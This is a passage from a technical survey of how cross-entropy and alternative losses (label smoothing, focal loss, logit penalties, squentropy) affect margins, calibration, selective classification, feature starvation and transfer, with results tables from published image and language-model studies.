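On MATH, models did best at a given number of samples when trained with N close to that number. Models trained for large N did worse with few samples, so the new loss is not better in general. The researchers also trained a small model to write formal proofs, applying the loss to each proof step. On miniF2F, a set of formal math problems, success within about 4,000 attempts rose from 37.4% with cross-entropy to 39.5% with the new loss at its best setting. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different settings gave 43.6%, while the cross-entropy model reached 39.5% with the same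 total number of attempts.

The problem was much milder when the model learned to write out its reasoning, as current models usually do. With cross-entropy, pass@64 fell only from 61.7% after epoch 3 to 60.9% after epoch 5, a drop close to the margin of error, while pass@1 rose from 9.0% to 9.9%. An approximate version of the new loss reached a pass@64 of 64.3% after epoch 5 but a pass@1 of only 7.8%. The steep decline in the table therefore occurred in a demanding case, where a model trains repeatedly on answers it cannot work out.

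### The coverage principle

With enough varied data, next-token training can cover good answers better than its loss would suggest. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind the MATH experiments) defines a model's coverage profile, a measure of how often the model gives a response far too little probability. For a number N, it is the chance that a response drawn from the distribution that produced the training data has a true probability at least N times the probability the model gives it, so lower values are better. If the coverage profile is low and the data contain good answers often enough, on the order of N samples from the model will usually include one.

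The usual bound on this chance uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which is the amount by which cross-entropy exceeds its minimum. For whole responses, the chance of failure is at most the divergence divided by log N − 1. But the divergence adds up over tokens and can grow in proportion to the length of the response, so for long responses the bound can exceed 1 and become uninformative.

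Suppose one answer to a prompt has a true probability of 0.001, and the training data contain 500 responses to that prompt. There is about a 61% chance that the rare answer never appears, in which case the model with the highest likelihood gives it a probability of zero. The divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of responses.

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* extends this to general models. It bounds the coverage failures of the maximum-likelihood model without the explicit dependence on response length that affects the divergence, and part of the bound shrinks as N grows. If a model gives some training responses less than 1/N of their true probability, each one lowers its log-likelihood by at least log N relative to the true distribution. A model with many such failures can't gain enough on other responses to offset this, so it can't have the highest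 likelihood. The steep penalty for low probabilities, which can make cross-entropy rank a more accurate classifier below a less accurate one, here limits how often the model gives rare but good answers far too little probability.

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that training finds the maximum-likelihood model. Gradient descent can do worse. For a simplified language model trained on each example once, the researchers prove that coverage under plain gradient descent can depend on response length. They also prove that dividing each step by a quantity close to the gradient's size removes this dependence.

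In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problem, while coverage at the end of training did not depend on length. In some runs, coverage got worse during training even as the divergence kept falling. In those runs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest divergence gave a lower pass@N than choosing one with a method designed for coverage.

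## Losses that weaken or remove the push: label smoothing, focal loss and logit penalties

If the shape of cross-entropy makes margins and confidence keep growing, changing that shape should change the growth. Researchers have tried many such changes, usually to improve accuracy or calibration, and their results also serve as evidence about surplus pressure. Label smoothing gives every training example a finite best margin. Focal loss leaves the best margin infinite but greatly weakens the push on confident examples. Under either loss, the best possible model still ranks the most frequent label for each input first, so both losses still favour accuracy.

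### A finite target for every example

Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a softened one. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the targets are

1 − α + α/K for the labelled class, and α/K for every other class.

With 10 classes and α = 0.1, these are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is cross-entropy measured against the softened targets, and on a single example it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal them. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so the best gap between the labelled logit and each other logit is

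log((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)) = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α).

At α = 0.1 this gap is about 4.5 for 10 classes and 9.1 for 1,000. The wider gap does not mean more confidence, because with 1,000 classes there are 999 other classes sharing the probability. The labelled class's best probability is then about 0.90, slightly less than with 10 classes, and the best margin m is about 2.2 instead of 2.3.

With label smoothing, the gradient with respect to a logit is still the predicted probability minus the target. If there are 10 classes and the labelled class has a target of 0.91, an example at a probability of 0.6 receives an upward push of 0.31 on its labelled logit, compared with 0.4 under plain cross-entropy. The push falls to zero at a probability of 0.91, and at 0.99 it is a downward push of 0.08.

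Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to make an image classifier more accurate. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that it also improves calibration. Smoothing with α = 0.05 cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 2.4%, close to the 2.1% that temperature scaling achieved. On ImageNet, α = 0.1 cut another network's ECE from 7.1% to 3.5%, while its accuracy stayed at 80.9%.

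In their translation experiment, a Transformer trained with label smoothing to translate English into German had a higher BLEU score than one trained on hard labels. BLEU, the measure developers cared about, rates a translation by its overlap with human ones. But the smoothed model had a worse cross-entropy on held-out text, whatever temperature the researchers applied to either model. Label smoothing itself causes part of this gap. If a word has a true probability of η, the prediction that minimises the smoothed loss is (1 − α)η + α/K, which preserves the ranking of the words but not their probabilities.

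### Clustering in place of margin growth

Label smoothing is one of many penalties that produce a finite target. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, studied the whole family in linear models. For two classes, they train on

(1 − α) log(1 + e^(−z)) + α f(z),

where z is the margin and f is any convex function that treats z and −z alike, such as z². The first term falls as z grows and the penalty eventually rises, so the sum has its minimum at a finite value z*. With f(z) = z² and α = 0.1, z* is about 1.1.

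A linear model usually can't give every example a margin of exactly z*, so it can only bring the margins as close to z* as the data allow. This takes a direction for the weights that makes the spread of the margins small relative to their mean, and then a length that puts the mean near z*, though only the direction affects accuracy.

Beck and colleagues prove this for normally distributed data. The margins are then also normally distributed, so the expected loss depends only on their mean μ and standard deviation σ. Scaling up the weights multiplies both by the same factor, which leaves σ/μ unchanged. At a fixed mean, a larger σ always raises the expected value of a convex loss. The best weights therefore have the lowest possible σ/μ, which means they point in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant (1936). This direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹μₓ, where μₓ is the mean of the inputs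 (with the signs of negative examples flipped, as before) and Σ is their covariance matrix.

For example, suppose two independent features both have a mean of 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Fisher's direction is (1, 1/4), which gives the noisier feature a quarter of the other's weight. This direction has a σ/μ of 0.89 and classifies about 87% of new inputs correctly, compared with 1.12 and about 81% for equal weights.

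With unlimited data of this kind, plain cross-entropy would find the same direction, because the true log-odds are then a linear function of the inputs with weights in exactly these proportions. The two losses give different results on finite, separable training sets. Plain cross-entropy then approaches the maximum-margin separator, which is determined by a few of the closest examples, while the penalized loss depends on all the examples.

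Beck and colleagues consider data in which one feature shows the class without any noise and all the others are pure noise. When the number of features is more than half the number of examples, the noise features alone can separate the training set. Plain cross-entropy then relies partly on them and makes mistakes on new inputs. With any convex penalty, however weak, the best weights classify new inputs perfectly as long as there are more examples than features. This is because weights on the informative feature alone can give every example a margin of exactly z*, and with that many examples no other weights do as well. With 1,000 features, the penalty therefore reduces the number of examples needed from about 2,000 to about 1,000.

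A weak penalty takes a long time to have this effect. In a simulation with 0.7 features per example, the model first overfitted and only much later generalized, a form of grokking. The delay grew without limit as α approached zero. The penalty's advantage shrinks or disappears when the informative feature is noisy, and for some combinations of noise levels the unpenalized model is more accurate.

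When there are more examples than features, the penalized loss of a linear model has a single minimum at finite weights. Gradient descent and sign descent would both end there if they converge, although they approach different separators under plain cross-entropy. Rescaling the noise features doesn't change the margins at this minimum, since rescaling the corresponding weights in the opposite direction cancels the effect.

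Beck and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR-10 images by training a linear classifier on fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy rose sharply when they added a z² penalty, then hardly changed with the penalty's strength. Magnifying the noise made the classifier without the penalty substantially worse but had much less effect on the penalized one. It remains unknown whether the same account holds when a network learns its features along with the classifier.

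### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the labelled class:

−(1 − p)^γ log p.

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues proposed the loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images, to make training concentrate on hard examples. On a hard label it still falls all the way to p = 1, so there is no finite target. Mukhoti and colleagues show that its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

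g = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

With γ = 3, g is about 1.3 at p = 0.1, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Focal loss therefore pushes harder than cross-entropy on badly misclassified examples and far less on examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence.

With focal loss, the margins of a linear model on separable data still grow without limit, but more slowly. At a large margin m, both 1 − p and −log p are about e^(−m), so focal loss is about e^(−(γ+1)m). The reasoning that gave log t for cross-entropy then implies that the smallest margins grow roughly as (log t)/(γ + 1), which is a quarter as fast when γ = 3. The loss still decays exponentially with the margin, so the weights should still approach the maximum-margin direction. Focal loss weakens the pressure to increase the scale of the weights without changing the separator that training approaches, whereas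 a convex logit penalty changes both.

Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 run described earlier with focal loss at γ = 1, 2 and 3, and observed the effect on scale in a deep network. Early in training, the last layer's weights were larger under focal loss, as expected because it pushes harder on hard examples. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, and the cross-entropy network ended with the largest weights. The focal networks' test losses stayed low, without the late rise seen under cross-entropy. Calibration improved with each increase in γ.

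They then compared losses on eleven pairs of dataset and network. The table gives results for five of the pairs, before any temperature scaling. Their label smoothing, with α = 0.05, divides α among the wrong classes only, which makes little difference when there are many classes.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy: ECE / error | Label smoothing: ECE / error | Focal loss, γ = 3: ECE / error |
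|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4% / 5.0% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 1.5% / 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% / 23.3% | 7.8% / 23.4% | 5.1% / 22.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3% / 49.8% | 15.2% / 47.1% | 1.9% / 49.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups (documents), convolutional network | 17.9% / 26.7% | 4.8% / 26.0% | 8.7% / 29.3% |
| SST (film reviews), Tree-LSTM | 7.4% / 12.9% | 4.8% / 13.2% | 16.1% / 12.2% |

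Focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of the eleven pairs. Its error rate was lower in five and higher in six, mostly by less than a percentage point, so it removed much of the overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing left the ECE about the same because it replaced overconfidence with an equal amount of underconfidence, as shown by the best temperature, which was 1.4 for cross-entropy and 0.7 for label smoothing.

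### Two errors that cancel

As noted earlier, focal loss is not proper. For two classes with γ = 2, suppose 80% of the examples with a certain input are positive. The expected loss of reporting q is

−0.8(1 − q)² log q − 0.2q² log(1 − q),

and its minimum is at about q = 0.63. A larger γ moves the best report closer to 0.5, though never past it, so the top-ranked class stays correct. Why should a loss that favours wrong probabilities produce better calibrated models?

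*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) splits focal loss into a fixed function that raises confidence and a proper loss applied to the result. At γ = 2, the function raises a confidence of 0.63 to 0.8. Training with focal loss is therefore the same as training with a proper loss on a network that has an extra, confidence-raising layer at the end. Users read the probabilities before that layer, so the model is underconfident on its training data. On new data, the usual drift towards overconfidence offsets this.

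The two effects are about the same size. For common values of γ and several classes, the confidence-raising function resembles temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.4 to 0.5. Networks trained on cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 to be calibrated on new data. The product of the two temperatures is about 1, so no further correction is needed.

This account also explains the poor result on film reviews. With two classes and γ = 3, Komisarenko and Kull's fitted approximation gives a temperature of about 0.27 for the confidence-raising function. The cross-entropy model on these data needed a temperature of 1.8, so the predicted temperature for the focal model is 0.27 × 1.8, or 0.49. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.5. Focal loss had therefore overcorrected by almost exactly the predicted amount, though a match in one run could be partly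 luck.

So the right γ depends on how overconfident the network would have been without it. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) reports that the benefit of focal loss varied greatly with network architecture, and that in one setting on CIFAR-100 a network trained with it was worse calibrated than an untreated baseline. Too large a γ also lowers accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues expected training to fail at γ = 7 or more, because the gradient almost vanishes while the model's predictions are still uncertain. Training at γ = 7 did work in Komisarenko and Kull's runs, but accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five random seeds, was 93.1%, compared with 94.3% at γ = 3 and 95.0% with cross-entropy. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, γ = 3 raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 51.6%.

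### Logit penalties that leave the margin free

Some penalties limit the size of the logits without limiting the margin. Developers of large language models often use z-loss, which prevents the output logits from drifting to extreme values during training. As *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) gives it, the full loss is

cross-entropy + λ(log Z)²,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits and λ sets the strength. Subtracting log Z from every logit makes the penalty zero without changing any probability. With two classes, the logits (0, −20) and (0, −40) both have a log Z of almost exactly zero, although their margins are 20 and 40. The penalty therefore fixes the common level of the logits, which accuracy and cross-entropy both ignore, and leaves the pressure on the margin intact. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes a related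 point: z-loss does not stop a single logit from falling towards minus infinity.

Soft-capping changes the model instead of the loss. According to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 models replace each final logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), which lies between −30 and 30, so no two logits can differ by more than 60. Cross-entropy still favours a wider gap, but the model can't produce one. A gap of 60 still allows almost total certainty, so the cap does more to prevent extremely large logits than to prevent overconfidence.

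*Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) proposes a loss that comes between these cases. Squentropy adds the average squared logit of the wrong classes to cross-entropy. This penalty holds the wrong logits near zero, but the labelled logit can still grow without limit. Across image, language and speech tasks, squentropy was better calibrated than both cross-entropy and squared error on 26 of 32, and had the best or equal best accuracy on 24 of 34. A Wide ResNet trained with squentropy on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 10.9% instead of 17.9%, and its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.5%. Like focal loss, squentropy reduced overconfidence without giving the margin a finite target.

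### Smoothing and the ability to abstain

Good average calibration does not guarantee that a model is less confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. This matters in selective classification, where a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a doctor. The system's coverage is the share of inputs it answers.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on ImageNet and a model that labels each pixel in street scenes, varying only the smoothing strength. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the models answered every case, but raised it among their most confident answers, and stronger smoothing raised it further. When the error rate on answered ImageNet images was limited to 1%, every smoothed model could answer almost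 no images.

The damage was worse on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and looked at the most confident tenth of a ResNet-50's answers, about 9,100 images. The plain cross-entropy model got 168 of them wrong, the model with α = 0.1 got 470, and the one with α = 0.3 got 905.

Their explanation comes from the gradients. Compared with plain cross-entropy, smoothing adds a downward push on the top-ranked logit, with an expected strength of

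α(1 − P(error)) − α/K.

Label smoothing's downward push is strongest on predictions that are almost certainly right. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, a prediction with no chance of being wrong receives a downward push of about 0.1, while one with an even chance of being wrong receives only about 0.05. If the model was equally confident in both, smoothing leaves it relatively more confident in the doubtful one. A model that learned the softened probabilities perfectly would still rank its predictions in the same order of confidence, so the problem arises where the model fits the data unevenly.

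A correction after training repairs most of the damage by dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence score. This works because, at the same stated probability, a smoothed model's mistakes have higher top logits than its correct answers, a difference that softmax discards. The correction did little for plain cross-entropy models, whose logits show no such difference.

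In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the same weakness to the form of the penalty. Label smoothing amounts to adding

α × (labelled logit − average logit)

to cross-entropy. When the model is right, this restrains the top logit. When it is wrong, it lowers the labelled logit, which was already too low. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification, though the total gradient still raises the labelled logit on every mistake, only less strongly than before. MaxSup penalizes the highest logit instead of the labelled one. The two penalties are identical on correct answers, so the finite target is the same.

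A small vision Transformer reached 74.2% accuracy on ImageNet with plain cross-entropy, 75.9% with label smoothing and 76.1% with MaxSup. Accuracy was 76.0% with only the part of label smoothing that compares the labelled logit with lower ones, and 73.6% with only the part that compares it with higher ones. Removing the comparison with higher logits added less than 0.1 points, so it barely reduces accuracy in ordinary label smoothing, even though it does when used alone. A ResNet-50 gained more from MaxSup, reaching 77.7%, compared with 76.9% for label smoothing and 76.4% for the baseline.

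MaxSup's advantage did not carry over to artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Error rates were 36.2% with MaxSup, 35.9% with label smoothing and 35.4% with plain cross-entropy, and these differences were smaller than the variation between set-ups. Models trained with the two altered losses were much better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy (an ECE of 14.5% and 15.8%, against 26.0%), so on these images the altered losses reduced overconfidence without improving accuracy.

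### Label smoothing in language models

Instruction tuning tends to make language models overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found this in every language tested, including ones unlikely to appear in the tuning data, and proposes label smoothing as a remedy. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned several open models with and without label smoothing. These are their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after tuning on one instruction dataset with a smoothing strength of 0.1.

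| Model | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |

Calibration improved greatly, and accuracy changed by half a point at most. The benefit was smaller in Llama 3 models with 3 billion parameters and smaller still in those with 1 billion. Huang and colleagues suggest that such models can't become very overconfident, so smoothing, which only corrects overconfidence, would have little effect on them. The models' internal vectors are short, which limits the size of the logits, and their vocabulary is large, so even a high logit leaves some probability for the many other tokens.

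Gemma-2-2B fits this explanation poorly. It is small and has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet it was by far the most overconfident of the three models and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its soft-capped logits, which they say make overconfidence easier to reach, but it is unclear how, since capping can only shrink a given logit. The failure on small Llama models seems better established than the reason for it.

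### Locating the source of the pressure

These comparisons are direct evidence that the shape of the loss causes part of the surplus. The image experiments changed the loss but kept the data, network and optimizer the same. The last layer's weights grew less, or confidence fell, while accuracy usually changed by about a percentage point or less. Most of the extra confidence from cross-entropy was therefore unnecessary for the accuracy these networks reached. In linear models, penalties with different formulas all stop margin growth, which suggests more specifically that the lack of a finite minimum causes that growth.

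Temperature scaling removes most of the overconfidence without changing the training loss, and focal loss does so by adding an opposite error. Neither result shows how the overconfidence arose. Part of it can come from fitting chance patterns in the training labels, as in the analysis by Bai and colleagues.

Changing the loss also affects more than the late push on confident examples. At γ = 3, focal loss alters the relative weight of easy and hard examples from the first step, and label smoothing acts on mistakes as well as on correct answers. A one-point change in accuracy could come from any of these effects. Different losses also produce different features, which affects how well the features transfer to other tasks. A cleaner test of the late push would switch the loss only after the network had fitted every training label.

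Losses that replace cross-entropy also shape the model in ways that accuracy doesn't require. Label smoothing pushes the model towards a particular gap between logits. It lowers very high confidence in correct answers, whereas cross-entropy would raise it further, and neither change is needed for accuracy. Each of these losses affects the trained model differently, even when developers choose them all for the same purpose.

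## Which features the loss favours

Two networks can give the same answers while relying on different features of the input. A network that sorts portraits by hair colour could use the hair itself or, if most of the blond people in the training set are women, signs of gender. Training accuracy doesn't distinguish between them, so which features a network learns depends on other parts of the training process, including the loss. Cross-entropy can leave useful features almost unlearned, but in a large comparison on photographs, its features were more reusable than those from eight alternatives.

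### How one feature starves another

An example pushes less on the weights as the network grows more confident in the correct label. At 99% confidence, the push is a fiftieth of what it was at 50%. If the network became confident by using one feature, every other feature in that example also receives a fiftieth of the push. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

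They analysed a class in which every example contains feature 1 but only a share λ of the examples also contain feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. For a network with one hidden layer, and under strong assumptions about the data and the initial weights, they proved that feature 2 alone produces a logit at most λ times as large as feature 1 alone does. Only a share λ of the examples strengthen the network's response to feature 2, and feature 1 makes those updates smaller because it also raises the network's confidence on those examples. Suppose λ is 0.1 and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on every example of the class. Feature 1 alone then produces a logit of 9.2, so feature 2 alone produces at most 0.92, or 72% confidence. If half of the examples contain feature 2, the limit rises to 99%.

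Training for longer adds little weight to feature 2. In a linear model of this case, the weight on feature 1 after t steps grows like log t, but the weight on feature 2 grows only like log log t. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the two weights are about 14 and 0.9 after a million steps. The maximum-margin separator gives feature 2 no weight at all. However, increasing the weight on feature 2 always lowers the loss, because it raises the margin of the examples that contain both features and leaves the others unchanged. Cross-entropy therefore has a surplus preference for using feature 2, but training does very little to increase its use.

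To test the idea, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a standard deep network on them. The network classified all the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. It had learned to use brightness and little else. The researchers think this happened because brightness was informative more often than other features: it helped in every image, while features such as whiskers were not always visible. Brightness may also be easier to learn.

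### The two-feature example

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrates the effect with points in a plane. The two classes form interlocking crescents, and the network has one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units. When no straight line can separate the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes. The horizontal coordinate alone is then enough to separate them, and the network ignores the vertical one. Its training loss is close to zero and its confidence is high, but the boundary passes very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), batch normalization, Adam and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

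A loss that enlarges margins can still leave the boundary close to the data. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the margin results for deep networks concern distances in the network's internal space, where the margin can be large even when it is small in the input space.

In the paper's definition, feature i starves feature j if strengthening i reduces the network's final response to j. For example, suppose a linear model with weight decay of strength 0.01 trains on one positive example with two features, both equal to 1. The weights settle at about 1.96 each. If the first feature is 3 instead of 1, the example's margin rises from 3.9 to 5.2 and its push falls from about 0.020 to 0.005. The second weight then settles at only 0.52, although the second feature has not changed. On a new input with only the second feature, the model's confidence drops from 88% to 63%.

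Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly across examples. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is a good approximation for very wide networks. Such a network would learn each direction independently under squared error, but under cross-entropy the directions interact, because how much an example changes the weights depends on everything the network has already learned about it.

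Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logit, one of the penalties described earlier that give each margin a finite target. In the linearized network, the final push from each example no longer depends on the strength of the features. The network can't keep lowering the loss by relying more on the strong feature, and it can use weaker features to bring the margins closer to their target.

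| Task | Test images | Cross-entropy | With spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered slightly to cause mistakes | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits | Colour cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour in portraits | All | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Hair colour in portraits | Worst group (blond men) | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In the second task, the network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour of the digit matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. The researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a network that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Spectral decoupling did not stop the network from learning colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the networks trained with cross-entropy and with spectral decoupling both followed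 colour and were right 9.4% of the time. But the cross-entropy network was almost certain of these answers, while the spectral decoupling network was less confident, so shape could override colour when both were present.

The size of these gains is somewhat uncertain. For the coloured digits, the researchers chose the penalty strength using the reversed test images, which nobody would have in practice. The competing methods were tuned the same way. The portrait version had four settings to tune, and it lowered average accuracy by three points because gender helps to predict hair colour in that collection. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation may even help when new data resemble the training data, by keeping the network from fitting weak, accidental patterns.

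### Starvation under the hinge loss

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also compared cross-entropy with the hinge loss, but they looked mainly at learning speed and did not test for starvation. Under simplifying assumptions, training with the hinge loss makes the network's output grow exponentially until it reaches the target of 1, where learning stops. With cross-entropy, the output's growth slows to roughly the logarithm of training time but never stops. The hinge loss is faster because its gradient with respect to the output stays constant until the output reaches the target.

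This does not protect weaker features. If the linear model above, with λ = 0.1, starts at zero and trains on the hinge loss in small steps, its weights stop at 1 and 0.09, whereas under cross-entropy the second would keep growing slowly. Starvation therefore happens because the gradient fades on examples that the network already gets right, not because cross-entropy keeps pushing for larger margins. With a loss closer to accuracy, the gradient would fade sooner. Learning a second feature does not improve accuracy when the first is sufficient.

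### Nine losses and the features they produce

Developers can reuse a network's features for other tasks by training it on a large dataset such as ImageNet, removing the last layer, and training a new classifier on the remaining features. The study by Kornblith and colleagues tested how the loss used in the original training affects this transfer.

For each of nine losses, they tuned the settings and trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last-layer features for each of eight other datasets, including food, birds, cars, pets and flowers. Separately, they trained the whole network further on each dataset (full fine-tuning).

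They also measured class separation on the ImageNet training images. Let the distance between two images be 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The index is then

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall).

If the average distance is 0.2 between two images of the same class and 0.8 between any two images, the index is 0.75. It reaches 1 when the feature vectors within each class all point in the same direction.

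| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average of eight, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid (a separate yes/no loss for each class) | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Dropout before the last layer | 77.5% | 0.461 | 72.6% | 54.7% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
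| Logits rescaled to a fixed length | 77.8% | 0.517 | 66.3% | 45.4% | 92.0% | 85.2% |
| Extra penalty on last-layer weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Penalty on squared logits | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Cosine loss | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Of the nine losses, plain cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet and the least class separation, but its frozen features transferred best, or tied for best, to every dataset except pets. The rank correlation between class separation and average transfer performance was −0.93. Results were similar with a second network design, Inception v3. On a set of 22,431 chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, cross-entropy features were significantly better for detecting four of five conditions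 and tied for best on the fifth.

A likely reason is that tighter classes contain less information about how their members differ. Two photographs of the same kind of car may differ in angle, colour or background, and a network that maps both to almost the same point has discarded differences that another task might need.

The exception fits this account, since 25 of the 37 breeds in the pets dataset are ImageNet classes. In another test, Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the last layer to recognize the original ImageNet classes, using 40,000 images that the networks had not seen. Cross-entropy features did worst, and more separated features did better. The alternative losses had in effect specialized the features for the ImageNet classes. The alternative losses also did slightly better on unusual pictures of those classes, such as sketches, where accuracy was 24.8% with the cosine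 loss and 21.8% with cross-entropy.

Full fine-tuning removed most of the differences. The best alternative loss was 0.2 points ahead of cross-entropy on average, which was not statistically significant. The cosine loss and the rescaled-logit loss remained about a point behind cross-entropy, mainly because of one scene dataset. The researchers compared the networks layer by layer and found that the choice of loss had clearly changed only about the last third of the layers. Those layers also change a lot during fine-tuning, which would explain why the original loss matters so little afterwards.

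### Equal accuracy, different features

Comparing nine losses leaves some doubt about the cause, because the losses differ in many ways and their accuracy varies by up to 0.9 points. In a second experiment, Kornblith and colleagues varied only the temperature in the cosine loss. This loss is ordinary cross-entropy, but each logit is the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the weights for a class, divided by the temperature, plus a constant for that class.

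| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Flowers, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

As the temperature increased from 0.04 to 0.08, accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

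The temperature has this effect because a cosine can't exceed 1. To give the correct class a probability of about 99.6% among 1,000 classes, its logit must be about 12.5 above all the others. If the constants are equal, its cosine must lead by 0.125 at a temperature of 0.01, 0.5 at 0.04 and 1.0 at 0.08. At higher temperatures, the features must point much more closely along the weights for their class before the loss becomes small, even though a far smaller lead would be enough to rank the right class first.

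This is strong evidence that training puts more pressure on features than accuracy requires. Training at the higher temperatures pulled each class's features together more tightly without improving accuracy on new images, and the extra tightness made the features much less useful for other tasks. Every run applied the same formula to the logits, so the strength of this pressure also depends on how the network produces its logits. Here, the limit on their size increased the pressure.

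### Tight clusters and distillation

Label smoothing also increases class separation, as Müller and colleagues had shown visually in 2019. They chose three classes at a time and plotted the last-layer features on the plane through the three classes' weight vectors. Networks trained on hard labels produced broad clusters, while label smoothing made the clusters much tighter and arranged them in near-regular triangles. Smoothing gives every wrong class the same target, so it encourages each image's features to be equally far from the weight vectors of all the wrong classes. Hard-label training lets the wrong classes' logits differ, so in a network trained that way, for example, some images of poodles lay closer than others to the tench, a fish. This variation almost disappeared with smoothing.

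Such differences matter in distillation, where a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). The probabilities of the wrong classes can help the student because they indicate which classes an image resembles. Developers often divide the logits by a temperature above 1 to make these small probabilities count for more.

On MNIST digits, a teacher trained on hard labels with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing instead of dropout lowered its error rate to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. To measure the information lost through smoothing, Müller and colleagues took 600 CIFAR-10 training images of airplanes and dogs and estimated how much information the difference between the two logits carried about which image was the input. The maximum was log 600, or 6.4, enough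 to identify the exact image. For a network trained with smoothing, the estimate fell late in training to slightly above log 2, or 0.69, enough to identify only the class.

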